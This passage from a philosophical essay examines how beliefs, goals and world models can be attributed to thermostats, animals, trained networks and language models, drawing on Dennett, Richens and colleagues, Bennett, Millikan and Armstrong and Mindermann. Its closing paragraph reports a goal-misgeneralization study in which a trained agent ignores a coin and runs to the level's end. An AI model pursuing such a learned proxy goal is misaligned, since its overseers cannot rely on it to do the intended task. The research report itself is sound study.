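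The argument depends on there being no good alternative, and since 1981 one has appeared. Neural networks now converse about almost any subject using numerical weights that nobody arranged as sentences. Researchers may still find sentence-like structures inside these networks, but they will have to look for them rather than assume they exist.

Dennett had a better argument for a looser kind of representation. The control mechanism of an ordinary thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so little about it is specific to temperature. Suppose an engineer gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the mechanism could do without being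 rebuilt. Eventually its organisation suits only one kind of surroundings, and people say that it contains a representation of them.

By this standard, even a plain thermostat represents the world in a very undemanding sense, and Dennett thought that no "magic moment" separates it from more complex systems. He held that an inner state is a representation because of its role in regulating an intentional system's behaviour. Successfully predicting a system's behaviour across a wide range of situations therefore limits what its internal mechanism could be, but still leaves many possibilities.

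### The good regulator theorem

Mathematicians have tried to replace such arguments with proofs. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best known, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less.

In the theorem, a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero when only one outcome can occur. As with maximising the chance of success, choosing at random gives the regulator no advantage. Conant and Ashby concluded, under several strong assumptions, that a good regulator always takes the same action in the same state of the system. They interpreted this rule, which assigns an action to each state, as a model of the system.

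A shutter whose job is to keep a photographer's darkroom dark does so perfectly by staying closed, whatever the light outside. Its rule assigns "closed" to every time of day, so nobody could use it to learn anything about the sky. The rule still counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. As Richens and colleagues say, a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence that a system has a model of its environment.

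A regulator can also be good in this sense without achieving anything useful. A heating system that keeps a bedroom at exactly 50°C all year makes the temperature completely predictable.

### Causal models from robust decisions

A better theorem would have to exclude the shutter. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, do this by considering decisions whose best choice depends on the environment, and asking what it takes to keep choosing well after someone interferes with that environment.

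Interference can reveal a difference between agents who otherwise behave identically. Suppose two walkers check a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella. One thinks the weather moves the needle, and the other thinks the needle brings the weather. On ordinary days they make the same decisions. But if both see a child push the needle to "rain", only the second walker takes an umbrella because of the new reading, and he gains nothing from carrying it if the day stays dry. To choose well after the child's intervention, a walker has to get the direction of cause and effect right.

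Interventions can also reveal probabilities. Take the farmer who should sow bean variety A instead of B once the chance of a wet year reaches 5/8. Suppose an experimenter who can control the weather tells him that she will force a wet year with probability r and otherwise leave the weather alone. If p is the natural chance of a wet year, the total chance is r + (1 − r)p. Suppose the farmer always makes the best choice, and he switches from B to A when r reaches 1/4. Then

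1/4 + (3/4)p = 5/8,

so p is 1/2. The experimenter has worked out the natural chance of a wet year from the farmer's decisions alone, without looking at rainfall records or asking him.

Richens and Everitt generalise this method. They show that if an agent makes the best decision after every intervention of a certain kind, and after every random mixture of such interventions, then for almost all decision problems its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has only small errors, though it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to decide nearly optimally.

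The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, which avoids the problem of separating beliefs from goals. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects utility. It therefore covers deciding whether to take an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not playing chess or walking through a maze, where each move changes the situation the agent faces next. Finally, it requires the agent to cope with an enormous range of interventions, so an animal that has only ever had to deal with a few kinds of change could do well in its own surroundings without such a model.

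### World models from many goals

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers actions that change the environment. It applies to agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many altered environments.

People use the term "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of how an environment changes, models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation to the probability that the world will move from one state to another after a given action. By their definition, a representation of the present state alone, such as a record of where the chess pieces stand, is not a world model.

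The environment in their theorem has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of steps that the agent has to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent may fail, but for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

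In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice that depends on one unknown probability. Suppose a robot can pull a sticky lever, which opens a door 30% of the time. The observer gives it the goal of either pressing the green button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or pressing the red button and then having it open more than k times. For k = 2, the red option succeeds 62% of the time, so a robot that maximises its chances presses red. For k = 3, the green option succeeds 65% of the time, so it presses green. The observer sees the robot switch at k = 3 and estimates that the lever works about three times in ten. The observer can repeat this for every action in every state.

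If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lever, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.007 for depth 10,001. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the depth-101 agent's error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a fairly competent agent may be badly wrong about rare events.

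An agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. An observer therefore can't work out the probabilities from the agent's choices.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random movement, and agents trained for longer could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This result is encouraging, though the environments were very small.

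### Containing a model and using one

The pole balancer shows how little it can take to contain a model in this sense. If its engineer has chosen the best gain k for a cost of 3 on squared tilt and 1 on squared effort, an observer who knows those costs can calculate the rate a at which the tilt grows on its own:

a = (k² − 3) / (2k).

A gain of 3 gives a rate of 1, and a gain of 4.65 gives a rate of 2, the correct rates for the slow and fast poles. The gain therefore contains information about how poles fall. But the machine stores one number and uses it only to multiply the tilt. The engineer may have found that number by trial and error, and neither she nor the machine needs to have predicted how a pole would move.

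Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem applies whatever the agent's architecture, so it also covers a table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. Such a table would contain a world model in the same sense that a planner does. The counting argument rules out the table for practical purposes, but it doesn't rule out compact programs that produce the same behaviour.

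The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to the roboticist Rodney Brooks than it may seem. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues take their result to show that no "model-free path" leads to general agents. They are right that a system can succeed at enough different long tasks only if its behaviour reflects the effects of its actions. Brooks could accept that and still deny that the system contains a model that it consults.

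*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is less than 1/2. An agent allowed to fail more often could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Given a choice between one success with the lever and three failures in a row, the best robot chooses the failures because they are more likely (34% against 30%), but it chooses one success over four failures in a row. From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that the lever's probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

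Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of his extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The agent may be unable to tell any state from any other and still count as containing a world model. It can satisfy the goals in the proof by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually take the right action in the right place often enough. It may not even be able to tell that it has achieved a goal. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

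This makes the goals in these proofs look like bets. A system that reliably bets well on how often a lever works must contain information about how often it works, and a system that does so for every action in every state must contain a great deal of information. The result is sound, but animals rarely face such bets. For example, a dung fly can time its copulations well without being able to pursue many other goals in the same environment.

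### Looking inside trained networks

To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal states. They often train a simpler program, called a probe, to read some feature of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activity. Then they alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change as though the board had changed. If they do, the network was using the information, something the theorems can't establish.

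Richens and colleagues cite several studies of this kind, and count work by Bush and colleagues from 2025 among the evidence that networks may learn to plan without being given a model or a planning procedure. They also describe a weakness of the method. Researchers usually train a probe on the correct answers, so when it succeeds, the model may be in the network, in the probe or partly in both. But a probe can find knowledge that a behavioural test misses, for example in a system that predicts accurately but plans badly.

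Strong play doesn't show whether a network plans. AlphaGo's network, which plays well without a separate search, might recognise kinds of position, or it might work out a few future moves internally. A researcher could test this by training a probe to find activity that seems to represent a move several turns ahead, then changing that activity to represent a different move. If the network's next move changes to prepare for the new later move, that is good evidence that it plans. If nothing changes, the network may still be planning in a form that the probe wasn't trained to detect.

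## Whether attributed beliefs and goals are real

A researcher who changes a network's internal activity and sees its next move change accordingly may have found one of the network's beliefs, depending on what beliefs are. Philosophers can agree about everything a person does, and even about what goes on in the person's head, and still disagree about whether the person believes anything.

Dennett compares his view with those of Jerry Fodor, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland. He asks whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and sets aside whether anything is ultimately real. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and anyone can define such points. Dennett's "lost sock center", for example, is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has lost. It is as well defined as a ladder's centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity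 helps people predict whether something will fall over. Dennett thinks beliefs deserve to be taken seriously because they, too, help people make predictions.

Suppose somebody says that Ella believes a gun is loaded. The five philosophers give different accounts of what would make this true.

| Philosopher | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Fodor | A sentence-like structure in Ella's brain that means "the gun is loaded" and guides what she does |
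| Davidson | The belief's place in a good interpretation of everything Ella says and does |
| Dennett | A pattern in her behaviour that this belief helps to describe and predict |
| Rorty | The usefulness of talking this way for the people who do so |
| Churchland | Nothing, because there are no beliefs |

### Looking for beliefs in the brain

Fodor and Churchland both think that beliefs are real only if a science of the brain would find them there. Fodor expects it to, and his best argument is that finding beliefs in the brain would explain why people predict each other so well. Dennett's computer-printed frames of black squares had a simple explanation of this kind, since the program printed perfect squares and then added errors. Fodor thinks that behaviour similarly comes from a clean process that works on sentences in the brain, and that slips, tiredness and observers' mistakes blur the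 result.

Dennett replies with frames made in almost the opposite way. Black dots are thickest around five points along each row and thin out gradually between them, so at first there are no edges. A program then repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line at random and gives them all the majority colour. Where 80% of the dots are black, the three have a black majority about 90% of the time, so dark areas get darker and pale areas paler. Eventually fairly sharp bars appear, although no instruction specifies bars. Beliefs that look sharply defined could also come from a process that contains nothing so sharply defined. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thought" it should get its queen out early. An opponent could benefit from knowing this, but the program contained no explicit rule to that effect.

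Churchland accepts that everyday psychology predicts people well, and has called it a marvellous intellectual achievement. He still thinks it is a false theory that neuroscience will replace. He mainly objects that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness and has barely improved since ancient Greece.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, offers a further argument on Churchland's behalf. Someone who knew the position of every particle in a woman's body could work out that she is sitting in the kitchen, but not the reverse. Describing her by her beliefs loses information in the same way. It also introduces noise, which matter itself does not contain. Someone who wants to describe exactly what exists should therefore prefer the longer account, which describes the particles.

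Champagne rejects this argument because every science leaves things out. Astronomers explain the motion of the planets with Newton's laws, which compress the record of their positions and ignore many details. If leaving out detail made beliefs unreal, it would make orbits unreal too.

That reply answers the argument from noise, but not Churchland's main complaint. Ptolemy's astronomy also gave a compressed description of the planets' movements, and astronomers abandoned it when they had a better theory. Beliefs could be abandoned too if neuroscience produced a rival that predicted people's behavior as well with as little effort. Dennett thinks this is possible but unlikely, because a description that follows every neuron would be too laborious to use.

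### Interpretations that disagree

Davidson thought that beliefs could be real without being separate items in the brain. He compared attributing them to measuring temperature. The same temperature can be given as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and it is still real. Likewise, an interpreter uses his own sentences to keep track of someone else's thoughts, and another interpreter may do equally well with different sentences. A statement about a person's beliefs can therefore be objective even if nothing in the person's head matches it word for word.

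Dennett thinks, however, that two good interpretations of a person might disagree about something important, whereas two thermometers with different scales never disagree about whether water will freeze. In his example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agreed on 940 and were right about 890 of these. On the other 60, each was right 30 times. Both are therefore right 92% of the time, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve.

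If Ella does kill herself, Brown wins that bet. But Jones can treat her suicide as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. A close look at her brain just before she acts would favour Brown, but neither man's method uses that kind of detail. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real, with no further fact about which one contains Ella's real beliefs. He doesn't accept every interpretation, though, and one that requires Ella to have mistaken the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates is probably just wrong.

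Dennett's case is possible, but it may show less than he thinks. A third observer who knew both interpretations would be right about 95% of the time where they agreed, and would know to expect a toss-up where they didn't. The toss-ups might occur because Ella is undecided about exactly those things, a fact about her that both Brown and Jones would have missed.

Rorty went further and denied that a way of talking succeeds because it matches reality. He argued that people can't compare a description with the world as it is before anybody describes it, so they can only compare descriptions with each other and keep those that suit their purposes. Dennett answers that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the hazards are. Astrologers also offer an elaborate system of patterns in human affairs, but people have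 got rich only by selling astrology, not by betting on its predictions. Rorty could accept both examples and add that prediction is only one purpose among many. But if people want to predict each other, whether talk of beliefs helps them do so is not up to them.

Many critics think Dennett's view makes beliefs too easy to have. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, and Block's conversation machine would fit the pattern of a thoughtful speaker for an hour. Critics also suspect that, on this view, whether something has beliefs depends on who is watching.

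### Martians who need only physics

Dennett reports a thought experiment by Robert Nozick in which Martians know physics so well that they can predict people particle by particle. Days in advance, they can predict the ink marks that will be printed as the closing figure of the Dow Jones index, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. They no more need to attribute beliefs to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. If only less capable observers need to attribute beliefs to predict people, then having beliefs seems to be no more than being too complicated for the observer to predict from physics alone.

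Dennett replies that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not how well it would work. He also thinks the Martians would miss something even if they predicted every physical movement. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 General Motors shares by telephone, and the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialled with another finger or spoken in a deeper voice, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Someone who doesn't know this has failed to understand the market, just as someone has failed to understand an engine if they know every atom of one spark plug but not that other kinds would fit.

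Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will follow Mrs Gardner's telephone call about dinner. Both correctly predict that a car will arrive with two people and wine. The Martian has to calculate all the traffic to do so, while the human knows nothing about the traffic, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

Dennett concedes that the story has a serious flaw. A Martian who competes with a human already treats her as someone who believes her prediction and wants to win. If he can see beliefs in her, he should be able to see them in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggests disguising the human so that her opponent takes her for another Martian. He concludes that beings who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. They may fail to apply it to people, but they must already have the concepts it uses.

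A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford raised another objection. If the Martian included his opponent's particles in the calculation, her prediction wouldn't surprise him. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still find it baffling that a body so cut off from the traffic could produce a true sentence about where the car would end up.

McGregor and Chrisley doubt that the prediction contest between the human and the Martian has much to do with beliefs. If the human watches a rock rolling down a rough slope and sees nothing that could stop it, she can predict that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, one bounce after another, would find this prediction as magical as the one in the contest. To understand it, he only needs to reason, without attributing any beliefs to the rock, that a rock that finishes at the bottom must have crossed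 the line.

They also object that Dennett's account is circular, because it explains the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and then explains beliefs in terms of the stance. Their alternative starts with a blob, described in purely physical terms, that can predict the movements of a ball. They argue that a super-scientist trying to make sense of the blob's success would have to relate the blob to situations that may not be actual, and that this relation is a simple forerunner of belief. This avoids the circle because they don't assume at the start that the blob believes anything.

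Their criticism of the contest seems right, but it doesn't affect the stockbroker example. The Martian could calculate that the market would have done the same thing if the broker had used another finger. If he grouped together all these ways of placing an order, he would have the pattern people describe when they say the broker wants the shares. So the pattern exists regardless of an observer's abilities, although his need for it depends on them. But the rock example shows that a real pattern need not involve beliefs or goals, so something else must distinguish the broker from the rock.

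### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, holds that a description in terms of beliefs and goals is legitimate only if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies.

Bennett describes a thermostat that closes its switch when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens it at 70. An observer may say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68, but this covers exactly the same behaviour as the statement about the switch, which mentions no goal. Bennett therefore thinks it is false, though instructive, to say that the thermostat wants something.

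An animal that hunts rabbits may run, dig, leap or keep still in response to many kinds of sights, smells and sounds. These signals share no physical feature that would explain the behaviour, but each is evidence that some action would lead to a rabbit. Saying that the animal wants a rabbit and does what it thinks will get one therefore groups the behaviour in a way that physiology doesn't, and lets an observer predict that the animal will go after the next rabbit by some means.

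The condition depends on the animal, not the observer, so it also answers Nozick. Davidson once took Bennett to mean that an animal would lose its beliefs once somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want flies. Bennett agrees if the creature recognises flies by many different clues. If one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, he sees no reason to say that the creature wants anything.

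By Bennett's standard, the machine that balances a pole has no goal, because "push back three times as hard as the tilt" describes everything it does. Yet attributing a cost function to it was still a claim that an engineer could test. Bennett's condition is therefore stricter than requiring a goal description to be informative. It is also a matter of degree, and a machine with many ways of keeping a pole up would come closer to meeting it.

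Bennett uses the same idea to choose between simpler and more sophisticated goals. When a monkey gives a leopard warning, it may want the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is near, or it may just want them to climb a tree. If it calls only when they are on the ground, the simpler goal covers every case. If it also calls when they are all in trees, its goal might be for them to be in a tree, whether they have to climb or only stay put. An observer should say that the monkey wants to change their beliefs only if no simpler goal covers every call. Bennett thinks it unlikely that any nonhuman animal will ever meet this standard.

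Unity alone doesn't support predictions. Suppose Joe hates forty cities for forty unrelated reasons, and by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. "Joe hates cities with wards" is true, but it gives no reason to expect him to hate the next one he learns about. An animal's many ways of catching rabbits might also be a coincidence. Bennett says that selection or learning would rule this out. If selection preserved these mechanisms because they caught rabbits, it has probably preserved others that nobody has seen yet. And if the animal can learn, it will probably pick up new ways of catching them.

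### Derived and original intentionality

Bennett's condition addresses whether a system has beliefs and goals, but doesn't specify what they are about. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it to remember milk. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. John Searle holds that a computer's states also have only derived intentionality, whereas human thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else's use of them. A program that adds two and three works the same way whether the numbers stand for apples or votes, so it seems only its users can determine which. Fred Dretske agreed that computers lack something essential, because they have no access to what their symbols stand for.

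Dennett began his reply with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When a coin with the right physical properties goes in, the machine enters a state that means, roughly, "this is a quarter". If a metal slug produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. Somebody could then move the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have the same size, weight and metal because American mints made them from the stock for quarters. If a local drinks company chooses the machine because it detects these coins, the state now means "this is a quarter-balboa" and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

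Searle and Dretske could accept all of this, since people built the machine and put it to use. Dennett's next example was meant to show that human beings are no different. In it, a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to sleep in a capsule until then. He builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. He can't foresee everything, so the robot has to make its own plans and form alliances with other robots. It may even pursue projects that put him at risk. If its states still have only derived intentionality because he built it to protect him, then human thoughts do too, since natural selection built people as machines that preserve their genes.

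Dretske thought that the robot could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, but could not have it when first switched on. Fodor objected that learning has no definite end point after which a state's meaning is fixed and the state can begin to be wrong. Dennett asked why learning by trial and error should produce real meaning when selection, which also works by trial and error, does not. This is a strong point against Dretske but a weaker one against Searle, who could say that neither process is enough.

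Dennett's view has the uncomfortable consequence that if human thoughts get their meaning from selection, and selection fits two readings of a thought equally well, no further fact determines what the thinker means. He imagined a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which so far has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, there may be nothing in their past that settles whether they have made a mistake.

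### Meaning from selection

Millikan also explains meaning by selection, but hopes to make meaning more definite. For her, a signal means whatever had to be true for the system using it to succeed, in the past cases that explain why that use survived. A frog's brain uses a signal from the eye to direct its tongue. This helped the frog's ancestors only when food was where the signal directed the tongue, so the signal means that food is there. When a lead pellet produces the signal, it is false, even though no person has interpreted it.

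Millikan's account explains how an animal can be wrong, which is difficult if a signal means whatever produces it. But it makes meaning depend on a history of selection. Bennett imagines an animal that, through a huge and lucky mutation, is born with many ways of pursuing a goal its parents never had. He thinks an observer may explain its behaviour by that goal straight away, provided the animal can learn. On Millikan's account, the new mechanisms have not been selected for anything, so their signals would at first mean nothing. Bennett's answer seems better for predicting what the animal will do, and Millikan's for identifying when it has made a mistake.

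Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett's comparison rests on a misunderstanding of selection. A programmer's work explains why a computer does what it does, but philosophers disagree about whether selection explains why any creature has its traits. Elliott Sober argues that it doesn't, because selection only removes creatures. Suppose a mutation gives a mother a useful trait, her brother lacks it and dies, and her daughter inherits it. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived.

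Karen Neander replied that when changes accumulate, selection can make complex traits much more likely to arise by removing rivals. Suppose a better eye needs two mutations, one after the other. The second must occur in a frog that already has the first, so if selection has spread the first from one frog to a million, the second has about a million times as many chances. Nanay claims only that Dennett needs Sober's argument to be wrong, not that the argument is decisive.

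Nanay has a separate objection that would apply even then. A designer can give a function to a particular computer or to a type of computer. Selection acted on the hearts of a woman's ancestors, not on her own, so their history gives her heart a function only if it belongs to the same type as theirs. Biologists can't define the type by its function without arguing in a circle. They can't define it by shape either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Defining it by descent seems to group too much together, since an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian have a common origin. Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because how far back to go depends on when the function changed.

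This second objection is less damaging than it looks. A biologist can classify the eagle's wing and the amphibian's leg as forelimbs, then ask what selection has preserved forelimbs for in the eagle's line over, for example, the last thousand generations. That number is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't presuppose the answer. Nanay himself says his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or that their intentionality differs from ours. It shows only that Dennett can't settle the matter without looking at how computers work.

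### Language models

By Dennett's criterion, a language model would count as believing that Paris is in France if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the model does. But the same network can defend opposite opinions in two conversations, so an interpreter first has to decide whether he is interpreting the network or the speaker in one conversation. He may predict each conversation well by attributing beliefs to its speaker, yet find no consistent set of opinions to attribute to the network. In either case, good predictions would not be enough by Fodor's standard, and someone would have to find structures inside the network that function as beliefs.

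Searle's objection applies however well the model talks, since its words could still get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text and those who read its answers. Dretske's position is more favourable to the view that the model has beliefs, because a language model acquires nearly all its abilities by learning. On Millikan's account, the answer would depend on what the training selected for. If training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, its internal states may have the function of tracking words rather than Paris. The case for beliefs about the world would be stronger if the model's training also depended on whether a robot it controlled picked up the right cup.

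## Where goal attributions fail

Whether beliefs and goals are real patterns or only a convenient way of talking, we have to explain why attributing them sometimes gives wrong predictions. The observer may have overestimated how much reasoning the system can do, attributed a goal that fitted its behavior only in familiar surroundings, or attributed one goal when it has several. The attributed goal can also be the opposite of the real one even when every prediction comes true.

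### A student who believes every consequence

Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* describes a student taking a first-year logic exam. She has learned the rules of logic and believes she should answer the questions with what she thinks is true. A perfectly rational agent with those beliefs would get full marks, because every answer follows from the rules. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already believes everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

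The standard model of belief, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, can't represent someone failing to notice a consequence of what she believes. In that model, believing something means ruling out all the possible worlds in which it is false. If a student's premises are true in every world she hasn't ruled out, then everything that follows from them is also true in those worlds, so in the model she believes all of it.

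Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downward. He didn't think the endless list of consequences was a practical problem, since an observer only has to assume that the system can reach the ones that matter at the moment. But in an exam, the observer wants to predict whether the student can reach the relevant consequences. Jago asks what rule the observer should follow when revising, and finds that two obvious candidates fail.

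Hintikka later suggested measuring how hard a statement is by how deeply it nests words like "every" and "some". "Everyone has a secret that somebody knows" nests three of them, so a student with a limit of two might get it wrong. But this rule sets no limit on statements without such words, so the student would still recognise every logical truth made from "and", "or", "not" and "if", including some too long for her to read. The other candidate is to count the steps of reasoning between a belief and the evidence for it, and to discard the beliefs furthest from the evidence. Both rules assume that a person reasons equally well about everything, but a mathematician may spend months proving a theorem and then miss a simple consequence of it.

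Jago would start from the bottom instead. The observer first lists the beliefs that the student has expressed or acted on, together with what she has directly perceived. He then adds whatever she could infer from these in a limited number of steps, using the smallest limit that explains her behaviour. Suppose an exam question gives her these premises:

- If the butler did it, the door was locked.
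- If the door was locked, the key was missing.
- If the key was missing, the maid lied.
- The maid did not lie.

She needs three steps to clear the butler. With a limit of two, she works out that the door was not locked and stops there. It sounds odd to say that she believes the door was unlocked, believes that the butler's guilt would mean a locked door, and still has no belief about whether he did it. Jago compares this to a row of colour patches running from red to orange. Neighbouring patches look the same but the ends don't, just as one step of reasoning hardly matters but many do. He also lets the observer ignore reasoning that is off the topic, so someone can think deeply about physics without thinking about footwear.

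This is an improvement, because an observer can estimate the limit from a few questions and test it on others. But Jago still attributes too many beliefs to the student, because he counts a sentence as a belief if any line of reasoning reaches it within the limit. If the exam has twenty questions of three steps each, then on this account a student with a limit of three already believes all twenty answers, although working them all out would take sixty steps. An examiner who knows the student has time for about thirty steps can predict that she will finish about ten questions. Jago also doesn't explain how to determine whether one sentence is relevant to another.

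### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

If one chess program has the goal of winning and always picks the best move for it, and another has the goal of losing and always picks the worst move for it, both play the same moves in every position. Watching more games therefore can't show which program has which goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. For every planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Therefore

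(−p)(−R) = p(R),

and the two pairs produce exactly the same policy. The observer in their proof already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so more data would not help.

Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because adding two minus signs to a program makes it only slightly longer. Simplicity also fails to rule out explanations that are plainly empty. Suppose the shortest program for the moves of the system that heads for one cell of a grid contains a target cell and a route-finder. We can call that entire program the "planner" and say that the system has a reward of zero everywhere. We can also put the entire policy into the reward, which gives the vacuous utility function again. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must together contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter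 than these. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't change this.

They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer, because it would have to specify every human bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

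Compression can therefore still show that a short program generates the behaviour and that the program searches for routes to a particular cell, but not which part of the program to call the goal. This doesn't matter for predicting the chess program, because "it wants to win and plays well" and "it wants to lose and plays perversely" give the same predictions. It does matter for helping the program, because someone who took over its pieces would have to try to win under the first description and try to lose under the second.

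An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to choose between the pairs, and behaviour alone can't supply them. Dennett's recipe already contains one, since treating a system as rational rules out perverse planners before any evidence comes in. But people are not fully rational, so the observer has to decide which of their actions are mistakes. He might instead assume that a system wants whatever its makers or natural selection favoured. This seems safe for a chess program that engineers tuned to win, but it is much less safe for people. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

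The observer can also look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens. Only two more tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. She wants money if her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, and she wants Bob if it uses his manner instead and calls when he seems likely to win. But the observer can tell these procedures apart only by knowing which part represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

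### Surroundings that differ from the past

Newly hatched sea turtles dig themselves out of the sand at night and crawl to the water. On a dark beach, they head towards the horizon over the sea because it is usually the brightest. If there is a lit road behind the beach, many crawl inland and die. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to lead animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones. Saying that the hatchlings want to reach the sea predicts their direction only on the dark beach, while saying that they head for the brightest horizon predicts it on both.

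An observer could keep the original goal and say that the hatchling wants to reach the sea but mistakes the road for it. The observer can test this by watching what the hatchling does when it reaches the road. If it wants the sea and can tell that it hasn't found it, it should turn round.

The best-known example of an apparent goal that turns out to be a routine is the digger wasp's visit to her burrow. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she goes in alone, and then comes out and pulls it inside. The visit looks like a sensible inspection. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this about forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in.

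Writers on the mind have often retold this as proof that an animal can look clever while mechanically following a routine. Most leave out that Fabre later repeated the experiment with another colony, where the wasps stopped inspecting the nest after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight inside. Inspecting again may not even be a mistake, since a moved cricket is a sign that something has disturbed the nest, and another look takes only a moment. Still, for predicting what a wasp will do the first time somebody moves her cricket, the routine is a better guide than the goal. To predict what she will do after that, an observer has to find out how quickly wasps in that colony change their behavior.

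Training can produce the same kind of failure in programs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

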